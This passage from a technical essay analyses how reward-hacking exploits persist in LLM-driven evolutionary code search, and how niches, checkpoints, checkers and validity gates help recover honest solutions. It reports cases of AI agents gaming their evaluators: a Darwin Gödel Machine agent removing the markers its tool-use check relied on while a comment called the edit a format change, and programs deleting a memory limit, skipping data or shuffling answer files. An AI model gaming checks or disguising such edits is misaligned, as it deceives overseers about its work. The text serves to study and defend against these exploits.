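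Zhang and colleagues noticed that the language model sometimes made up results from tools it had not used, including reports that tests had passed. They therefore ran the system for 150 iterations with a new score, averaged over three tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for not making up tool use and, after that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating one.

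Agent 96 scored 1.67 honestly. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, then tried ways of handling invented results, such as deleting them from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, the second of which removed the markers the check looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking functions were hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible.

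The edit was easy to mistake for cleanup. It replaced the marked lines with a structured record of each tool call, and a comment in the new code described it as a format change. An auditor who saw only the finished agent would have found a reasonable logging system, but comparing the agent with its parent showed that the markers were gone.

On the project's web page, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's developers say the traceable lineage of changes let them catch this behaviour quickly. They did not test how long it would have taken without that record, and a perfect score after two modifications might have prompted an inspection anyway. Neither account describes using agent 96 to expose agent 114, although the archive held both.

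## What persists, what can be recovered, and how flagged candidates are removed

A niche protects any solution that occupies it, including an exploit, and an evaluator with one loophole may have others. In the audit by Oved and colleagues, the Cloudcast evaluator accepted plans that sent no data and plans that misreported their own price. Each exploit can occupy its own niche and take places in the population that a lineage of intended solutions could have held.

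### Three loopholes instead of one

Suppose an honest lineage scores 1 and three exploits score 10 each, with all four lineages more than a sharing radius apart. Under fitness sharing, the niches' total scores are 1, 10, 10 and 10, so the honest lineage gets 1/31 of the places on average. With roulette-wheel selection and a population of 100, the probability that it gets no places is (30/31)^100, or about 4% per generation, so it lasts about 27 generations on average. A 95% chance of surviving 1,000 generations would require a population of 302, or 104 if there were only one exploit.

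The other methods also do worse. These figures and the others below for honest and exploiting lineages are calculated from the rules, not measured in runs.

| Method | What the figure measures | One exploit | Three exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with roulette-wheel selection | Honest places in 100 | 9 | 3 |
| Sharing in the (μ+1) algorithm | Smallest population that protects a lone honest solution | 11 | 31 |
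| Deterministic crowding | Honest lineages left out of 100 after 1,000 generations | 37 | 5 |
| Five islands with no exchange | Chance that at least one never finds an exploit | 97% | 49% |

The crowding row uses an assumed probability of 0.001 per generation that an honest lineage finds each loophole. The island row uses an assumed probability of 0.5 that an island finds each one during the run. The size of the scores still doesn't affect clearing in the (μ+1) algorithm, but clearing there needs a population of four times the niche capacity instead of twice.

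Three exploits form three niches only if the distance measure separates them. If an output distance put them all in one niche, the honest lineage would regain its 9 places.

### Weak exploits with time to improve

Niches also give the weak exploits they keep alive time to improve. Suppose an exploit scores 0.5 against an honest solution's 1, and one copy in 10,000 gains a mutation that raises its score to 10. Under plain proportional selection, a single such exploit in a population of 100 accounts for about two copies in total before it dies out, so its chance of reaching 10 is roughly 0.02%. Under sharing, it holds a third of the places, or about 33 copies in every generation, and its chance of reaching 10 within 1,000 generations is about 96%.

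As with NEAT's species, a designer can't shelter promising honest designs in this way without also sheltering weak exploits, except by identifying the exploits.

A weak exploit tends to stay on the island where it arose. OpenEvolve copies only the top programs to other islands, so the exploit spreads once it outscores the intended solutions around it. By then it also scores high enough to displace intended solutions on the islands it reaches.

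### When the evaluator changes

Designers usually respond to an exploit by closing the loophole, which changes the score function partway through the search. If a lineage of intended solutions still holds 9 of 100 places in the population when the exploits' score drops to zero, recovery is fast. Under proportional selection, the whole next generation descends from the intended solutions. The (μ+1) algorithm takes about 250 offspring to recover.

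Whether a converged population can recover depends on how the designer closes the loophole. On TwoMax, suppose the all-zeros peak is the exploit and every member of the population is the all-zeros string. If the new evaluator halves the scores on the slope leading to that peak, the peak scores n/2 and its near neighbours score less. A mutated offspring can then enter the population only by flipping at least half its bits at once, which for 100 bits takes about 10⁷¹ attempts. If the new evaluator instead scores the whole slope zero, a line of descent can drift back to the middle in a few hundred mutations and climb the other side, so the search has effectively started again. Drift is less useful for programs because most random changes break them, so restarting from the initial program is probably quicker.

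*Let the Barbarians In* recommends giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, so that useful code in them survives. That is sensible for a program that tries to do the task and fails. But reducing an exploit's score may leave the population on the exploit, just as halving the slope on TwoMax leaves it on the old peak.

### Theorems about changing score functions

Researchers call this kind of search dynamic optimisation, and they have proved a few results about when a population helps. Dang, Jansen and Lehre (2016), in *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima*, study a best region that moves over time. They mainly assume that, up to a stated number of steps ahead, a single mutation of any currently best solution lands in the new best region with at least some constant probability ρ (rho). In their example, a string scores 1 if it is within a certain number of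 bits of a hidden target and 0 otherwise, and the target jumps at random times. A single solution eventually ends up outside the region, where every string scores 0 and the scores give no direction back. A large enough population under strong enough selection keeps track of the region, and the probability of losing it falls as the population grows. The population must not be too large, though, because the target may move while the algorithm is still evaluating one generation.

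That result doesn't depend on niches. The population recovers because the new optimum is one mutation away. Whether a patched loophole meets this condition depends on the exploit. The empty-list program B differs from a correct sort by one line, so one edit can repair it. Poudel and colleagues could also undo each of their cache-eviction exploits with one edit, but the repaired policies did worse than the best existing method. Dang and colleagues also assume that the search doesn't influence how the target moves. A designer who closes a loophole because the search found it breaks this assumption, since the change removes the score of the solutions that fill the population.

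Sudholt surveys two direct comparisons of protection methods. In the first, Oliveto and Zarges analysed BALANCE, a function that splits a string into two halves. The score rises slowly with the number of ones in the right half and much faster with the length of the run of ones at the start of the left half. Any string whose left half is all ones is optimal. Every τ (tau) generations, the right half switches between rewarding ones and rewarding zeros. If more than seven-eighths of the right half becomes ones, or becomes zeros, the string falls into a trap, a high-scoring region cut off from the optimum by strings that score zero. The right half is easier to improve, so when switches are rare the population tends to reach a trap before it finishes the left half.

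| Method | Conditions | Time to find the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, or a ban on duplicate strings | μ somewhat below √n, and τ above 20μn | Expected time at least n^(c√n) for some constant c |
| Deterministic crowding | μ polynomial in n, and τ above about 22μn | Exponential, almost certainly |
| At most one candidate per score | μ above n − 2(√n − 1) | Order μ·n³, almost certainly, for any τ |
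| Sharing combined with crowding, two candidates | Single-bit mutations, any τ | Order n² with probability of about one half or more |

The last method also has a constant probability of never finding the optimum if τ is above 12n + 1. The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on TwoMax, where crowding does well and allowing only one candidate per score does worst. Crowding fails on BALANCE because its lineages are independent and each one runs into a trap, much as every lineage of intended solutions eventually finds a loophole that is easy to reach. Allowing only one candidate per score works because once the population holds a candidate for every score inside a trap, no further lineage can settle there.

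BALANCE's optimum never moves, unlike a patched evaluator's, and only the slope in the right half changes direction. The theorems therefore show that a method that keeps two peaks on one function may keep nothing useful on another, but they don't measure how fast a population recovers after a fix.

The second result, by Lissovoi and Witt, concerns islands. In their function MAZE, the best string moves one step at a time along a path from all ones to all zeros, but in every third iteration the previous string scores higher than the new one. An algorithm that keeps a single solution is therefore sometimes on the old string when the path moves on, and with high probability it loses the path even if it tries nearly n offspring at each step. A number of islands proportional to log n, each with one solution, is enough to stay on the path, because some island is almost always on the right string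 and migration copies its solution to the rest.

The proof requires phases of order n³·log n steps and migration between all islands in the first iteration of each phase. If migration happens at other times, the islands may still fail. For a designer who closes a loophole, this suggests re-scoring every program and then migrating immediately, while honest programs rank highest. Migrating just before the fix would spread the exploit. The designer knows when the change happens, so the timing is easier to get right than in MAZE.

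### Saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the population, or of its best candidates, from an earlier point in the run. It is stored on disk, outside the population, so no exploit can displace it. After closing a loophole, the designer can re-score the saved candidates and continue from the latest ones that still do well. Ishibashi and colleagues store each program in Vesper as a branch in Git, a version-control system, so any of them can be restored with its ancestry. Poudel and colleagues could still report their non-exploiting program from iteration 1073 even though the search had dropped it.

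Unlike a checkpoint, a niche lets the honest lineage keep improving. Suppose an exploit appears in generation 200 of a search with 100 candidates, and the designer notices it in generation 1,000. With checkpoints alone, honest solutions have had 200 generations of work. With fitness sharing against one tenfold exploit, they also get about 9 candidates in each of the next 800 generations, or about 7,200 evaluations, equivalent to 72 more full generations. The lineage has about a 94% chance of surviving that long. Against three exploits, it would almost certainly die out within the first 200 of those generations, leaving only the checkpoint.

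Detecting the exploit earlier helps more than either. Detecting it one generation sooner saves 100 evaluations, nine of which would have gone to intended solutions in the niche.

The two methods also combine well. Under sharing, a lineage's expected share doesn't depend on its current size, so putting one saved solution back into the population restores the lineage's full expected share in the next generation. With three tenfold exploits, the designer would have to do this about 37 times in 1,000 generations. The designer doesn't need to know which solutions are honest, because the rule can be to restore a saved member of any niche that dies out, but this rule also revives extinct exploits.

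Unlike niches, checkpoints miss any intended design that would have appeared after the exploit took over. Resuming from a checkpoint without closing the loophole is also likely to produce the same exploit again.

### Whether exploiting lineages find the next loophole first

Exploits that survive a patch might be close to the next loophole, but correct solutions can be just as close. Suppose the designer of the sorting tests bans empty outputs. A program that returns only the first number in the list still passes the order check, and the empty-list program and the correct sort are each one edit away from it. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would rule out both the empty-list and first-number programs.

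No study appears to have measured this for niches. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write strategies that score well under simulated regulations, such as airline ticketing rules. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a written patch to the rules, and later strategies that violated a patch earned nothing.

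In runs of 100 iterations on five sets of rules, the highest scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Later strategies often reused an earlier mechanism, changed only enough to satisfy the wording of the patch. A model trained on historical regulations found more of the planted loopholes in settings unfamiliar to it than models trained directly on those settings. The best version led by more than 15 percentage points, although picking the best of several versions inflates that figure.

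Seeing the patches was not enough to cause this. Across 32 sets of historical rules, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. A model with fixed weights that received the same growing list of patches found 43%, fewer than the 54% it found in a single round of sampling without patches. So the skill seems to have been in the weights. An evolutionary search usually passes on programs without changing the mutating model's weights, so surviving exploits would probably give less of a head start. They can still influence the model when the system shows them to it as examples.

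Liu and colleagues also tested a population search, in which a language model mutates and combines strategies. The search found loopholes that seemed separate but often closed together once patches accumulated, whereas the loopholes the trained model found lasted much longer. A count of exploiting niches may therefore overstate how many repairs a designer has to make. Language models judged the strategies and simulated their effects in all these experiments, so the percentages are approximate.

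### Removing flagged candidates

A designer who can recognise some exploits need not wait for a complete fix. A human or automatic checker can flag suspicious candidates one at a time, and the effect of flagging them depends on which method maintains the niches.

Under deterministic crowding, the best time to remove a flagged candidate is before it competes with its parent. If the checker flags an exploiting child, the algorithm rejects it, and the honest parent keeps its place at the loss of one evaluation. A missed exploit replaces its parent permanently. A checker that catches 44% of exploits, as the monitor in *Terminal Wrench* does, lowers a conversion rate of 0.001 per generation to 0.00056. After 1,000 generations, about 57 of 100 honest lineages then remain instead of 37. A false alarm does little harm, since the honest parent survives and can produce a similar child later. If the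 checker wrongly flags 5% of honest children, improvement slows by about 5%.

This assumes that the checker misses exploits at random. If it always misses one kind, the lineages that find that kind get no protection.

Flagging an exploit after it has replaced its parent helps much less. The algorithm can set the exploit's score to zero, but the non-exploiting parent is gone, and lineages elsewhere can't fill its place. Any child that scores zero or better, even one that doesn't run, can then replace the exploit. The designer would have to restore the parent from a lineage record. Grid cells in OpenEvolve have the same problem because they don't keep the program that the exploit overwrote.

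Under sharing, a score of zero for every exploit frees all their places in the next generation. Partial detection has a weaker effect, which depends on whether flagged candidates stay in the niche count. Suppose 44% of a tenfold exploit's copies are flagged. If they score zero but stay in the count, the niche's total score falls from 10 to 5.6, and the honest share rises from 9 places in 100 to 15. If the algorithm deletes them before it computes the niche counts, the remaining exploits divide the full 10 among themselves and the honest lineage still gets only 9 places.

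| Share of exploits flagged and scored zero | Honest places in 100 against one exploit | Honest places in 100 against three exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 3 |
| 44% | 15 | 6 |
| 90% | 50 | 25 |
| 99% | 91 | 77 |

The table assumes that flagged copies stay in the count and that the checker judges each copy independently. Members of a niche are often near-identical, so a checker may well give them all the same verdict. A single miss would then leave the exploit's whole niche intact, and a single false alarm would wipe out the honest lineage. Saving a copy of each niche before removing it allows recovery from a false alarm.

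In NEAT, a species' quota of offspring depends on its mean score, so giving a flagged network a score of zero reduces its species' quota. In a population of 150 with 136 exploiting networks in one species and 14 honest networks in another, flagging one exploiting network gives the honest species less than a tenth of an extra place in the next generation. Wrongly flagging one honest network takes about one place from that species. Flagging all the exploiting networks gives the honest species all 150 places.

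An exploit inside the honest species is harder to handle. If the checker misses it, the species' mean rises from 1 to 1.64 and its quota from 14 places to 21, but the exploit's descendants soon fill those places because the species breeds from its best scorers. If the checker catches the exploit later, the stagnation rule may still remove the species, because the honest networks can't beat the exploit's record of 10. To prevent this, the designer has to reset that record as well as the exploiting network's score.

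### Vesper's inspector and simpler filters

The most detailed test of such a checker is in Vesper, where a second agent reads each program's code after the evaluator has scored it. Ishibashi and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as the checker in every run, even when the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs.

The circle-packing experiment compared runs with and without the inspector. Each run had 40 million tokens, and any score above 3 in the uninspected runs was treated as invalid. The table shows two runs per setting.

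| Model writing the programs | Access to other islands' history | Best valid score with inspector | Best valid score without | Programs with inspector | Programs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |

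Ishibashi and colleagues write that the inspector improved results with the stronger model, but the best valid scores with the inspector were equal to those without it in one setting and lower in the other. The runs with the inspector also produced about a quarter fewer programs from the same budget. The weaker model produced no flagged programs but scored lower with the inspector, which Ishibashi and colleagues attribute to its overhead. Two runs per setting are too few to be sure of any of these differences. The comparison also gives little evidence of the inspector's accuracy, since nobody counted the exploits it missed or the honest programs it flagged.

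On this task, discarding scores above 3 worked as well because the exploits scored in the billions. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a similar filter on Cloudcast that discarded every program scoring above 0.015. The best honest programs scored about 0.01, and exploits typically exceeded 0.015. One exploit searched the running program for the evaluator's own functions and used them to try out candidate plans. The filter would also have discarded an honest program that scored more than about 50% above the previous best, and let through an exploit that scored 0.014. The researchers applied the filter after the run, so it did not stop exploits from becoming parents.

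A checker can also act before a program runs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on a model trained to build machine-learning systems, describes a judge model that reads each program during reinforcement learning. Flagged programs never run and get a reward of −0.5. The judge was added because models had shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it. In the system's separate evolutionary search, only programs with a positive reward can be parents for improvement or crossover, and the rest go to a debugging step. Sending flagged exploits to debugging might suit cases like the cache-eviction policies, where the exploit differed from a legitimate program by only a few characters.

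### Validity gates and smaller edits

A gate checks that a candidate's output is valid before its score counts. This doesn't require judging the code, and on a precisely defined task it can block nearly all exploits, as on the two geometry tasks where Oved and colleagues found none. According to *Let the Barbarians In*, ShinkaEvolve admits only correct programs as parents, while OpenEvolve has no such gate and relies on the evaluator.

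A gate can still check the wrong property. The Cloudcast exploits that misreported their price delivered all the data, so they passed the check for complete delivery. Running them again gave the same false price, because the simulator read prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network. Only comparing the two networks exposed the exploits. Oved and colleagues recommend recording a coverage number for each candidate during the run, such as the share of transactions scheduled, which would have made their re-runs unnecessary.

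Another option is to make tampering ineffective. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model, in which the evolving program may change any part of the code. When the program runs, the evaluator inserts its own training data, validation data, sequence length and loss function, which overrides any edits to them. An exploit that changes the loss function therefore gains nothing, and the method doesn't rely on a checker that could make mistakes. The best evolved program reached the target loss in 172.7 seconds, against 175.2 for the previous record, so the search could still find real improvements under this restriction.

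Gates and niches work well together, but under sharing most of the benefit comes from closing the last loophole. Against three exploits that each score ten times as high, the honest lineage holds 3 places in 100. It holds 5 after one loophole is closed, 9 after two, and all 100 after three. Under crowding, each closed loophole reduces the rate at which honest lineages convert to exploits by the same amount, so even the first repair helps noticeably.

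Restricting edits reduces the number of exploits that reach a gate. *Let the Barbarians In* gives two examples from searches that let the model rewrite whole files. In one, the model deleted the variable that held a memory limit and then caught the resulting error, so the program ran without the limit. In the other, it skipped part of the data it was meant to send, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. Confining the model to small edits inside a marked block would have kept it from removing the memory limit. This works only if the system enforces the block, which OpenEvolve did not do in the cache-eviction runs.

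Small edits also make an exploit more likely to share a niche with its honest parent when distance is measured on code. A designer who limits edits to small ones therefore has more reason to measure distance on behaviour.
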